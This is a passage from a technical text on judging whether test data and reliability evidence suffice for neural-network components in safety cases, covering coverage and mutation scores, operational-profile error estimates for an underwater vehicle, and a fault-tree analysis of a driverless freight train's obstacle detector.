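
To calculate a mutation score, testers make deliberately damaged copies of the network, called mutants, and count how many they can distinguish from the original using the dataset. They can damage a trained network directly, such as by adding noise to its weights or switching off a neuron, or they can change the training data or training program and train a new network. For example, they could train a stop-sign recogniser without any snowy images.

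Damaging a trained network directly is much faster than retraining it. In *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023), mutation analysis for a small network that reads handwritten digits took less than 49 minutes with directly damaged networks and more than 123 hours with retrained ones. Critics object that direct damage does not resemble the mistakes that developers make.

### Datasets of equal size

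The early evidence was mostly unfavourable. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its result in its title; robustness here means how well a network withstands small changes to its inputs. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural images and can even coincide with finding fewer faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison of two ways to generate test images. Changing images to increase coverage again exposed fewer defects than changing them by following the network's gradients, the method used in the attack on the stop-sign recogniser. However, retraining on the gradient-based images did not repair the defects that the coverage-based images had exposed, so the coverage-based method had found different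 defects.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, tested the link with faults more directly. Because several misclassified images may have the same cause, they grouped these images by visual features and counted each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in a group. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that group but only 28% and 30% of those in other groups, so the groups are meaningful but imperfect.

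They then drew 60 random test sets of each size and calculated the Spearman correlation between each score and the number of faults found. This correlation is 1 if the sets rank in the same order on both measures and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The table gives the results for a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Score | 100 images | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |
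|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Geometric diversity | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

With 60 sets, correlations smaller than about 0.25 could easily be due to chance, so none of the first four scores shows a reliable link here. Some scores reached significance in other combinations of network and set size, but not consistently. For a small digit-reading network, the correlation for boundary coverage was −0.30 with 100 images and 0.32 with 200, both significant.

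Geometric diversity did better. It measures how much the images in a set differ from one another and doesn't use the activations of the network under test. Its correlations were similar for three other networks, but still weak. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the rankings.

### Datasets of different sizes

*TEASMA* reports far higher correlations. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used eight combinations of networks and public image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and counted faults by the same grouping method. Across random subsets of the training data, the correlation with the share of faults detected was at least 0.98 for mutation score and at least 0.99 for both kinds of surprise coverage and for input distribution coverage.

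Subset size probably explains most of the difference from the earlier study. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues varied the size of the subsets so that they ranged from finding almost no faults to finding almost all of them. A subset of 10,000 images will usually fill more buckets and contain more kinds of error than one of 100 images, even if the score has little to do with faults. This would explain why four very different scores, including one that doesn't involve the tested network, all did almost perfectly. To be useful, a score has to predict faults better than the number of images does. The earlier study tested this for surprise coverage by holding size constant, and the link mostly disappeared. It did not include mutation score.

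The correlations also don't provide a common pass mark. A mutation score of 0.8 went with finding about 20% of the faults in one combination and about 80% in another. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues therefore don't use the score directly. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw many subsets of the training data and calculate the score and the share of faults found for each.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the share of faults from the score, for this network only.
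3. Calculate the score of a new test dataset and read the predicted share, with a margin of error, off the curve.

This check needs no labels for the new dataset, so a team can run it before paying people to annotate the data. On subsets of the real test data, predictions from mutation score had a typical error of 9 percentage points, compared with 17 for distance-based surprise coverage and 18 for input distribution coverage. For seven of the eight combinations, the predictions from mutation score tended to be too low, which is the safer direction. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did so badly that it was dropped from this comparison, even though its correlation on the training data had been almost perfect.

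How testers calculate the mutation score matters a great deal. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7, which the original network classifies correctly. One mutant misclassifies the first two images and another misclassifies all four. The standard score is the share of mutants that fail on at least one image, which is 100%. A stricter version counts the classes on which each mutant fails. The first fails on two of the ten digits and the second on three, so the score is (2 + 3) / (2 × 10) = 25%. The correlation of at least 0.98 is for the stricter version, while correlations for the standard score ranged from 0.45 to 0.92.

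The method assumes that the test data resemble the training data. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues reply that if the two differ, the network will do badly on the test and the team will know to retrain it. But both datasets can lack the same condition. The railway pictures in Sahu and Carlan's experiment contained no fog, so a network could have done well on a test dataset predicted to find a high share of faults and still failed in fog. That share is based only on faults that at least one image in the original test collection can reveal. Finding 100% of them therefore means only doing as well as that collection, which may also leave out relevant conditions.

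*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) identifies pathways of neurons associated with failures and reports that networks failed more often on artificial images that covered more of these pathways. The pathways can help developers find where a network goes wrong. Their coverage is less convincing as a measure of adequacy, because a high failure rate may come from a single fault that many images trigger.

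### Neural Coverage and the falling score

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) argues that counting neurons one at a time is the basic mistake. Neurons in a layer work together, and their values are continuous, so dividing them into "active" and "inactive" loses information. The paper lists eight requirements for a better measure and proposes Neural Coverage to satisfy all of them.

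For a single neuron, Neural Coverage is the variance of its values over the test images. For a layer of m neurons, testers also calculate the covariance of every pair, which measures how strongly the two vary together. They add the absolute values of the variances and covariances and divide by m². The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores, and a higher score is supposed to indicate a more varied dataset.

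Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show what goes wrong with a simple example. Two test images give one neuron the values +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is

(10² + 10²) / 2 = 100.

Two more images give it the values +5 and −5, and the variance becomes

(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²) / 4 = 62.5.

The dataset now contains everything it did before and two additional tests, but its score has fallen by more than a third.

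A coverage measure should be monotonic, meaning that additional tests never reduce it. Otherwise, a manufacturer that has agreed to test until the score reaches 90 could fall below the target by adding useful images and get back above it by deleting them. The measure also needs an upper bound. Without one, nobody can say what share of the possible total 90 represents, or why testing should stop there and not at 900.

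Yuan and colleagues noticed that variance can fall, so they update the score only when a new input increases it. This makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come before +5 and −5, the score is 100 and the second pair is ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to only 62.5 when the larger values are added. Two laboratories could test the same network on the same images in different orders and disagree about whether the score had reached 90.

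Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the test data 20 times for each of three networks on two image collections. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. These gaps are much smaller than in the four-image example, but large enough to decide whether a dataset passes a fixed threshold. The score did not vary when the order stayed the same, so testers could make the result repeatable by agreeing on one order in advance, but the chosen order would still be arbitrary.

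The score is also summed over layers, and the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so a score meant to describe the whole network mostly describes that layer. Adding up covariances also hides which neurons vary together. In an example from Kim and colleagues, neuron 2 varies with both neuron 1 and neuron 3 in one layer, while only neurons 1 and 3 vary together in another. The two layers can receive the same score.

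They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which would distinguish the two layers, though they acknowledge that it would not solve the more basic problems. It would also create a new problem, because the determinant is zero if any neuron's output never changes, or if a layer of 1,000 neurons is tested on fewer than 1,001 images.

Yuan and colleagues reject the comparison with ordinary software coverage. They argue that a neural network has no natural list of items to cover, and that even a score of 100% does not show that testers have explored all of the network's behaviour. The CIFAR-10 training images alone gave one of their networks 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2. They therefore don't define a maximum for Neural Coverage and tell developers to raise it as far as they can. A score that has stopped rising is a sign that the tests have covered nearly all of the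 network's behaviour.

An upper bound is not enough to make a score a good guide to whether a test dataset is adequate. Neuron coverage is bounded, monotonic and independent of order, but it is still a poor guide. A score that has stopped rising is also a weak reason to stop adding tests, because the score also stops rising when a team keeps adding the same kind of image.

The two groups also disagree about how to compare the measures. Yuan and colleagues made 10,000 copies of 100 test images by adding random noise. They argue that the 10,000 original test images are more varied than these copies and should score higher. For one network, k-multisection coverage rose by 8.5 percentage points with the originals and by 27 points with the noisy copies, while Neural Coverage ranked the originals far ahead. Kim and colleagues object that a network can respond to noisy copies as it would to new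 images, so nobody can say in general which set is more varied. For a claim about pedestrians, Yuan and colleagues have the better argument, because a thousand noisy copies of one person provide almost no evidence about other people, even if the network responds to each copy differently.

Kim and colleagues are more persuasive about faults. Yuan and colleagues expect images designed to fool a network to have higher coverage than ordinary test images, because those images reveal more errors. But a dataset of only such images would leave ordinary driving untested, so a test set can reveal many errors without covering the domain. Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped invent surprise adequacy, a competing measure that did poorly in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, but readers can check the critics' arithmetic.

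Both groups see a use for Neural Coverage in generating tests. Yuan and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images step by step, keeping changes that raised the score, and 8,716 of the 10,000 resulting images caused errors, compared with 4,730 when the changes were random. Kim and colleagues consider this part of the study well designed. A search for failures can use a score that has no maximum, because it only compares the scores of two images to decide which to keep.

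### A common tool and its defaults

A team that wants to use these scores must first find working software. Industrial developers interviewed by You and colleagues said that the tools required different workflows, fitted badly with their other software and were hard to adopt. Some scores had no public code. The developers also found it difficult to choose between the scores.

*ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) summarises these interviews and presents a free tool meant to remove the practical obstacles. The tool calculates neuron coverage and its main variants, surprise adequacy, input distribution coverage, boundary coverage and both kinds of mutation score through the same commands. It stores intermediate results, such as the activations on the training data, so that a team doesn't have to recalculate them for every dataset. It also records the settings with each result, which matters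 because a different threshold can change a score completely.

ADEPT works only with networks built in Keras, one of several common software libraries, and it does not include Neural Coverage. To measure input distribution coverage, users must supply a trained autoencoder. ADEPT's default settings make the scores easy to calculate, but they don't help a team decide which score to trust or what value is high enough.

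Kao and colleagues' tool calculates the mutation score as the share of mutants that the dataset exposes. In *TEASMA*, this standard version tracked faults much less closely than the stricter version did, so the *TEASMA* results for the stricter version don't support a score from this tool. A team using the tool would also have to fit its own curve to convert the score into a predicted share of faults.

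### A high score in a safety case

None of these scores accounts for hazards. An image of a lamp post can add as much neuron coverage as an image of a person in a dark coat, and a mutant that confuses two kinds of cloud counts as much as one that misses children ten metres ahead. A high score therefore can't show that a detector misses few enough pedestrians, and it can't replace the data requirements that engineers derive from a safety goal. The main experiments also used networks that classify whole images, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to detectors that locate people in a street.

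A score could still help to answer a specific doubt about the evidence, such as whether the test images are too similar to support a claim. A team could reply that the images produce a wide range of activations and expose most of the mutants. This reply is stronger if the team compares its dataset with random datasets of the same size, because a large dataset would get a good score anyway. A low score is more informative than a high one. If 3,000 new images produce hardly any activations that the old ones didn't, they may all show the same few pedestrians.

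Surprise adequacy could also help engineers find a group of inputs that nobody thought to list. SMIRK's verification images of a construction worker would probably have stood out from training images of three adults in ordinary clothes. A team could sort its unlabelled recordings by surprise, look at the most surprising ones and decide whether they show something that matters for the safety goal. It would have to leave these hand-picked recordings out of any estimate of the failure rate.

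Mutation score is the easiest of these measures to connect to a hazard, because testers can choose each network's weakness. Besides a network trained without snow, they could train others without pedestrians in dark clothes, wheelchair users or rain. The share of these weaknesses that the test dataset exposes would provide information about safety that the share of randomly damaged networks it detects does not. This would take a lot of computation, because the team would have to train every mutant several times to account for differences between training runs. Engineers would also have to decide which weaknesses to create, which requires the list of dangerous conditions that these scores were meant to make unnecessary.

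## An underwater vehicle and test results weighted by operational use

Researchers at the University of Liverpool and their partners weight test results by how often a component will meet each kind of input, a frequency that neuron coverage and similar scores ignore. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried this method on a small simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment. They consider test evidence sufficient if it shows that the component's error rate in use is below a limit derived from the safety of the whole vehicle.

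Suppose the vehicle's classifier meets three conditions, with these invented figures:

| Condition | Share of use | Error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Cloudy water | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Cloudy water and a failed lamp | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |

The products add up to an operational error rate of 0.0057. A dataset with equal shares of the three conditions gives an error rate of 0.107, almost 19 times as high. More than half of the errors in operational use come from the rarest condition.

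Weighting corrects this, as it did for the dataset enriched with night-time pedestrians. With 1,000 images from each condition, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.0010. A random sample of 3,000 images from normal use gives a standard error of 0.0014 and contains only about 30 images with a failed lamp.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that the usual way to measure accuracy already relies on an operational profile. It assumes that inputs occur in use in the same proportions as in the test dataset, even though developers often balance their data on purpose. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) add that searches for errors may waste effort on inputs that hardly ever occur. Some artificial images are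 that rare, but rarity alone is a poor reason to skip a condition, because its importance depends on its frequency multiplied by its error rate. That product is highest for the failed lamp.

### From a collision to a limit on the classifier

The vehicle follows a planned route through a simulated wave tank containing a pipe, a gas tank, a gas canister, an oil barrel, a floating ball and a docking cage. A neural network has to recognise these six objects so that other software can avoid them.

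Dong and colleagues started with a HAZOP. One entry applies the guide word "wrong value" to the data passing from the object detector to the path planner. The cause is a misclassification, and the consequences include erratic navigation, an unsafe distance from the equipment and a collision. The suggested remedies are acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier and a larger distance from the equipment whenever the vehicle is uncertain.

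The team then arranged causes and consequences into chains of events and combined the chains into a fault tree. The top event is the loss of a safe distance, and misclassification is one of the basic events at the bottom. Engineers can start with a tolerable probability for the top event and work down to a limit on the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi). An input is the image in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise, so a long video of one barrel counts as one input.

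The paper doesn't give probabilities for the tree, but invented ones show how the calculation works. Suppose human divers come too close to the equipment in 1 of 1,000 inspections, and the vehicle must do no worse. The engineers reserve half of this 0.001 probability for thruster faults and other causes, which leaves 0.0005 for misclassification. If acoustic guidance fails to correct 1 misclassification in 20, the vehicle may misclassify something in at most 0.0005 / 0.05 = 1% of inspections. With ten objects per inspection, the limit on the misclassification probability is about 0.001 per object.

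The classifier in the example, with a pmi of 0.0057, would fail. The engineers could retrain it, or they could improve the acoustic guidance until it fails only about once in 114 misclassifications. Both calculations assume that the camera and the acoustic guidance fail independently.

Dong and colleagues propose using human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but found too little data on how safely these people work. They urge manufacturers and operators to collect it. Without that data, the team can measure the classifier's pmi carefully but has no limit to compare it with.

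### The four steps

Dong and colleagues explain their method with a simpler problem posed by Siemens Mobility, in which a model classifies points in a square. The classes might stand for red and green traffic lights.

1. They divide the square into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. From the distances between points with different labels, they chose cells 0.004 wide, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
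2. They estimate how often each cell occurs in use. Kernel density estimation places a small hill on each recorded point and adds up the hills. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, is approximately its probability.
3. They draw random points from each cell and count how many the model misclassifies. The correct label comes from the recorded points in that cell.
4. They multiply each cell's probability q by its error rate e and add the products:

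pmi = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + qₘeₘ.

The method assigns an error rate of 1 to a cell with conflicting labels, which is cautious. For a cell without recorded points, it takes the model's own majority answer as the correct label. This is not cautious, because a model that classifies every red light in such a cell as green gets an error rate of 0 there.

The published results suggest that this matters. The table includes two more artificial datasets, one with sparse training data and one with dense.

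| Dataset | Error on test points | Estimated pmi | Upper bound (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

If the test points are a fair sample of use, the upper bounds are far too low. The ordinary error rate is almost ten times the bound for the sparse data, which probably has the most empty cells, and 1.5 times the bound for the dense data. Dong and colleagues concede that the majority vote fails in regions where the model is usually wrong, and suggest detecting such regions or paying people to label more points. For a safety case, it would be better to give empty cells a pessimistic error rate until someone has labelled them.

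### Carrying the uncertainty to the result

Engineers know neither the frequencies nor the error rates exactly. If all these estimates are independent, the variance of the pmi is the sum over all cells of

e² · Var(q) + q² · Var(e) + Var(q) · Var(e).

The upper bound with 97.5% confidence is the estimated pmi plus 1.96 times the square root of this sum.

Suppose that in the underwater example only the figures for the failed lamp are uncertain. Its share of use is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and its error rate is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The three terms are then 0.00000225, 0.00000025 and about 0.00000006. The standard deviation of the pmi is 0.0016, and the upper bound is about 0.0088. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from not knowing how often the lamp fails, so testing more images with a failed lamp would hardly lower the bound. To lower it, the team would need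 to learn more about how the vehicle is used.

The estimates are not independent, though, because the cells' probabilities must add up to 1 and each recorded point affects many neighbouring cells. In the Siemens problem, the hills had a width parameter of 0.2, equal to 50 cells. Treating the errors as independent lets them cancel out over 62,500 cells, which helps explain why the upper bounds are so close to the estimates. Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify but note that other reliability models assume it too. They expect Bayesian methods could relax the assumption.

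### From points to camera images

Each image from the vehicle has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers. Even splitting the range of each number in half would produce cells whose total count has about 59,000 digits. Nobody can test them all, and almost all of them would contain meaningless pictures.

Dong and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated the operational profile from these. They then turned points in the compressed space back into images. Around each image they defined a small region, in which every pixel value can change by up to 0.06, and estimated how often the classifier fails there. They tested a random selection of regions and calculated

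pmi ≈ (sum of weight × error rate) / (sum of weights),

where each region's weight is its estimated frequency in use.

The upper bound in this version accounts only for the random selection of regions, not for uncertainty about the frequencies, which was the main problem in the failed-lamp example. Dong and colleagues defend this by arguing that the estimates are fairly reliable and that the team tests only a small share of the regions.

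The weights also count common conditions twice. The regions are centred on recorded images, which the method assumes are a representative sample of use. Common conditions therefore supply most of the regions, and each of those regions also gets a high weight. In the three-condition example, 1,000 representative images would include 900, 90 and 10 from the three conditions. A plain average over these images gives the correct pmi of 0.0057, but weighting them again by 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 gives 0.0012. The double weighting probably made little difference to the underwater results, because the vehicle's profile was nearly flat.

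The paper shows the vehicle's pmi only as curves, which settle as the team tests more regions. It gives numbers for the detector's average precision and, for two public image datasets, error rates and pmi. In each case the team compared normal training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network.

| Experiment | Measure | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
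| Underwater vehicle | Average precision on test images | 91.7% | 85.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Error on test images | 8.5% | 16.3% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Estimated pmi | 31.5% | 9.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Error on test images | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Estimated pmi | 0.047% | 0.018% |

For the vehicle, adversarial training lowered the average precision but improved the pmi. On the photographs, a team would likewise choose the normally trained network if it went by test error, but the adversarially trained one if it went by pmi. Dong and colleagues regard the pmi as more informative because it also covers inputs close to each image.

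The method assumes that every image in a region is equally likely, so it tests mostly random noise, whereas real cloudy water changes neighbouring pixels together. A network could be poor at ignoring random noise and still recognise barrels well in cloudy water, or the reverse. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that natural variations such as lighting may follow a different distribution, and say that a safety case must justify its choice of distribution. Until someone has done so, it would be wrong to present the pmi of 31.5%, which is an error rate on noisy versions of photographs, as the error rate in use.

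In a further study with a real ground robot and five traffic signs, adversarial training reduced average precision from 98.8% to 80.1%. For the one-way sign, it fell to 52%. Dong and colleagues warn that the training may make the classifier less reliable overall.

### One label per cell and one average for all errors

The method needs cells small enough that all inputs in a cell share one label, but large enough to be worth testing. Dong and colleagues rely on earlier findings that, in several image datasets, the distance between images of different classes is much larger than the small changes used in robustness tests. They believe some safe cell size exists for every real classification task.

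This is plausible for clear pictures of a pipe and a ball. In very cloudy water, a barrel and a gas canister might produce almost the same image, so no useful cell size would separate them. Adding images to a dataset can also reduce the smallest distance found in it, but never increase it. Dong and colleagues reply that engineers should keep checking the distance during operation and divide the input space again if it changes. This precaution is sensible, but earlier results based on cells that were too large would no longer be valid.

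Like unweighted recall, the sum counts every error equally. Dong and colleagues count only safety-related errors in their safety argument, and a fault tree can set a separate limit for each type of misclassification.

This answers the objection for types of error, but not for differences between situations. Suppose an error leads to a collision 1% of the time in clear or cloudy water, because the vehicle usually gets another look, and 50% of the time with a failed lamp. Multiplying the three products by these probabilities gives 0.000009, 0.000018 and 0.0015. The failed lamp accounts for 53% of the errors but 98% of the expected collisions. A team can include these probabilities in the sum, but it has to estimate them for each condition.

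The published argument also covers only classification. Dong and colleagues leave the detector's other tasks to future work: locating objects, finding them in time and tracking them.

### Adding wrong labels and use outside the intended scope

A low error rate within the intended conditions is not enough if the component sometimes works outside them or if the test labels are wrong. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) accounts for these problems in one calculation. Its example is a car that must stop at stop signs in Germany. A dangerous failure occurs if the recogniser misses a stop sign and gives no warning that its answer may be wrong. The target is a probability of dangerous failure below 0.002, with 99.99% confidence in the statistical estimates.

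The safety case has two branches. In one, engineers argue that they have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. In the other, they argue that the component meets its numerical target, using claims about the derivation of the target, the test results, the intended scope, the runtime warnings and the quality of the data. The combined formula is

P(dangerous failure) ≤ (t + l)(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g).

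Here t is the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, l is the share of wrong labels, and o is the probability of use outside the intended scope. The car warns of a share d of the misses within the scope and detects a share g of the use outside the scope.

Kläs and colleagues add one factor at a time and calculate how high t may be:

| Factors included | Highest permitted t |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 |
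| Use outside the scope, o = 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Warnings for misses, d = 0.30 | 0.0021 |
| Detection of use outside the scope, g = 0.495 | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels, l = 0.001 | 0.0015 |

With 100,000 images of stop signs and no other factors considered, the recogniser must miss fewer than 149. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, it must miss fewer than 64, because Kläs and colleagues assume that each wrong label hides a dangerous failure.

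Kläs and colleagues are equally pessimistic about use outside the scope and count every undetected case as a failure. If o(1 − g) alone reaches 0.002, the argument fails regardless of the test results. The value of g in the example assumes that half of the cases outside the scope occur because the car has left Germany, and that satellite positioning detects 99% of those. They also recommend more general detectors of unfamiliar images, but would not include their effect in the formula because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

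The value of d comes from a test in which the monitor flagged 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but the lower confidence bound is only about 30%. The formula doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that warned about every image would appear excellent. The formula also assumes that the monitor catches 30% of the failures hidden by wrong labels, although no test has shown this and Kläs and colleagues expect wrong labels to occur on difficult images. Without that assumption, the permitted t in the last row falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0011.

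The more serious gap is that the formula has no term for a biased test dataset. Kläs and colleagues require the images to be representative but leave bias and missing conditions to future work. Their figures are also illustrative, so the formula still needs a trial on a real system. It is still useful because it makes engineers state how much of the permitted failure rate each weakness uses up. Engineers who only promise good labels in a safety case can't show that 1 wrong label in 1,000 uses up half the permitted rate.

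### Estimating and updating the profile

Both calculations depend on knowing how people will use the system. If the vehicle's lamp fails twice as often as expected, the operational error rate rises from 0.0057 to about 0.0087 without any change to the classifier. A car's intended scope can also become outdated, for example if the design of stop signs changes, so Kläs and colleagues let the probability of use outside that scope grow over time. They also combine fleet data with cautious expert estimates.

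Dong and colleagues reply that estimating the profile is manageable because the recordings need no labels. Engineers can also use data from similar products, expert knowledge and simulation, then update the profile in operation and watch for sudden changes. This works best for common conditions, because a rare condition will appear only a few times even in a long record. Recordings from older vehicles may also be of little help in estimating the profile for a new use.

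Many later studies take the profile as given. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds artificial profiles from public test datasets and leaves estimating real, changing profiles to future research. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that one model scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user who needs the first skill nine times out of ten would see about 87% accuracy, while a user who needs the second skill that often would see about 59%. The paper also warns that deployment records can be incomplete, because important tasks may be rare and users may give feedback selectively.

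Engineers can at least show how much a short record leaves open. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems built from several language models, uses an imprecise Dirichlet model, which replaces a single starting belief about the profile with a range of them. If a condition occurs m times in M recorded inputs, its estimated share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where s sets the weight of the starting belief. Suppose 100 recordings from the underwater vehicle include 90 in clear water, nine in cloudy water and one with a failed lamp. With s = 2, the failed lamp's share lies between 1% and 2.9%, and the operational error rate between 0.0056 and 0.0115. Had the lamp never failed in the recordings, the upper estimate would still be 2%, so a condition that engineers have listed stays in the calculation even without a recorded example. The range still understates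 the uncertainty, because it shows the effect of different starting beliefs and not the full effect of chance in such a small sample.

*CUBICS* (2026) updates its estimates of both the component's performance and the operating conditions. It starts with almost no knowledge of either and learns from successes and failures in operation, describing each situation by rain, wind and time of day. During this period, the component could run in shadow mode, receiving real inputs without controlling anything. Someone still has to check whether each answer was right, and learning about rare conditions is still slow. In a run of 5,000 inputs, the length of the simulated trial in *CUBICS*, a condition that makes up 1% of inputs would appear about 50 times, which is enough to notice an error rate of 30% but not to tell 0.1% from 1%.

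## Driverless freight trains and the step from hazard rate to test images

Dong and colleagues drew a fault tree for their underwater vehicle but published no probabilities for it. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, quantify a similar tree for a freight train with no staff on board. They start from a limit on how often the train may overlook an obstacle, and conclude that cameras alone could meet that limit with today's error rates. Their conclusion depends more on the assumption that six recognisers make their mistakes independently than on the test images.

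### One missed obstacle in ten million hours

Paris has had a driverless metro line since 1998, but such metros run on protected tracks, usually with doors along the platforms. A freight train on an ordinary European line can meet a car on a level crossing or a person on the track. Results from road vehicles don't apply directly, because a train has to detect obstacles from further away and determine whether they are on its own track. The study covers trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. From that speed, a train that slows at 0.7 m/s² needs almost 800 metres to stop.

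The hazard is that the obstacle detector reports "no obstacle" when there is one. Gleirscher and colleagues set the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one such report in about 1,140 years of continuous running. This rate falls in the second-strictest of the four safety integrity levels, the railway counterpart of the ASILs for cars. They consider it strict enough because a freight train that hits an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. Two earlier risk analyses support the rate, but the European railway standards did not yet set a rate for driverless trains.

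The hazard definition covers only obstacles within the detector's range, so the limit protects people only if that range is longer than the braking distance.

### Six recognisers and two layers of voting

No single recogniser comes close to the limit, so the design combines several. A module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, although two differently trained networks would also be allowed. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, so the module misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it.

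The fault tree has two main routes to the hazard. The channels may give contradictory results that the voter mishandles, or both channels may fail at the same time. The second can happen because both cameras deliver bad images undetected, or because both recognisers miss the obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues require the strictest development process for the voter, the wiring and the ordinary software, and assume that these parts then contain no design errors. Random hardware faults remain in the tree but hardly affect the result, which is almost entirely the product of the recognisers' error rates.

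The complete detector has three modules and a second voter. The train keeps going only if all three modules report a clear track, and it brakes as soon as they disagree. The detector overlooks an obstacle only if all six recognisers miss it.

The calculation uses a miss probability of 0.04 per channel and two demands per day. A demand is an occasion on which there is an obstacle or the camera images are degraded. Neither number is a measurement of a real train. Published results suggested that no recogniser of either kind had a miss probability below 0.02, and 0.04 leaves some room above that. If all errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

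| Arrangement | Probability of a miss per demand | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 0.0016² = 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The last figure is almost 300 times lower than the limit. For a single module, Gleirscher and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which doesn't match their inputs. One demand a day would give 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, so they may have used the wrong frequency. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a later technical report by Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), gives the correct 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error doesn't affect the result for three modules.

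Multiplying six probabilities makes the requirement on each recogniser very weak. The detector would still meet the limit if every channel missed 10% of obstacles, because 0.1⁶ × 2/24 is 8.3 × 10⁻⁸. Only 29 obstacle images without a failure are needed to rule out a 10% miss rate with 95% confidence. That is too few to justify putting a driverless train into service, so the argument must depend far more on something other than the images.

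The design could also produce too many false alarms. Peleska and colleagues assume ten images a second, so six channels together process 216,000 images an hour. If each channel wrongly reported an obstacle in one image in a million, the train would stop about five times a day. These stops would be less dangerous than needless braking in a car, because the signalling system keeps other trains at a distance, but no railway could run a timetable with so many of them.

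Peleska and colleagues suggest that with better recognisers, two out of three modules could be enough to declare the track clear. Under the same assumptions, each channel would then have to miss no more than about 2.5% of obstacles.

### Equivalence classes and the coupon collector

Gleirscher and colleagues still need to show that the neural network's miss probability is as low as they assume. They divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into equivalence classes instead of counting misses in a random sample, because confirming a very small error probability that way would take a very large sample.

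Two images belong to the same class if one can gradually change into the other without passing through an image that the network labels as free of obstacles. An image of a red van might change into one of a blue van this way. If every gradual change from a van to a fallen tree passes through an image that the network labels as free of obstacles, the two are in different classes. The classes come from the network's mathematics, so they need not match the categories a person would choose.

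Testers then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, familiar to anyone who has tried to fill an album with randomly packed stickers. With ten equally common stickers, a collector needs on average

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 stickers,

because most of the later ones are duplicates. For m classes with unequal probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the average number of draws is

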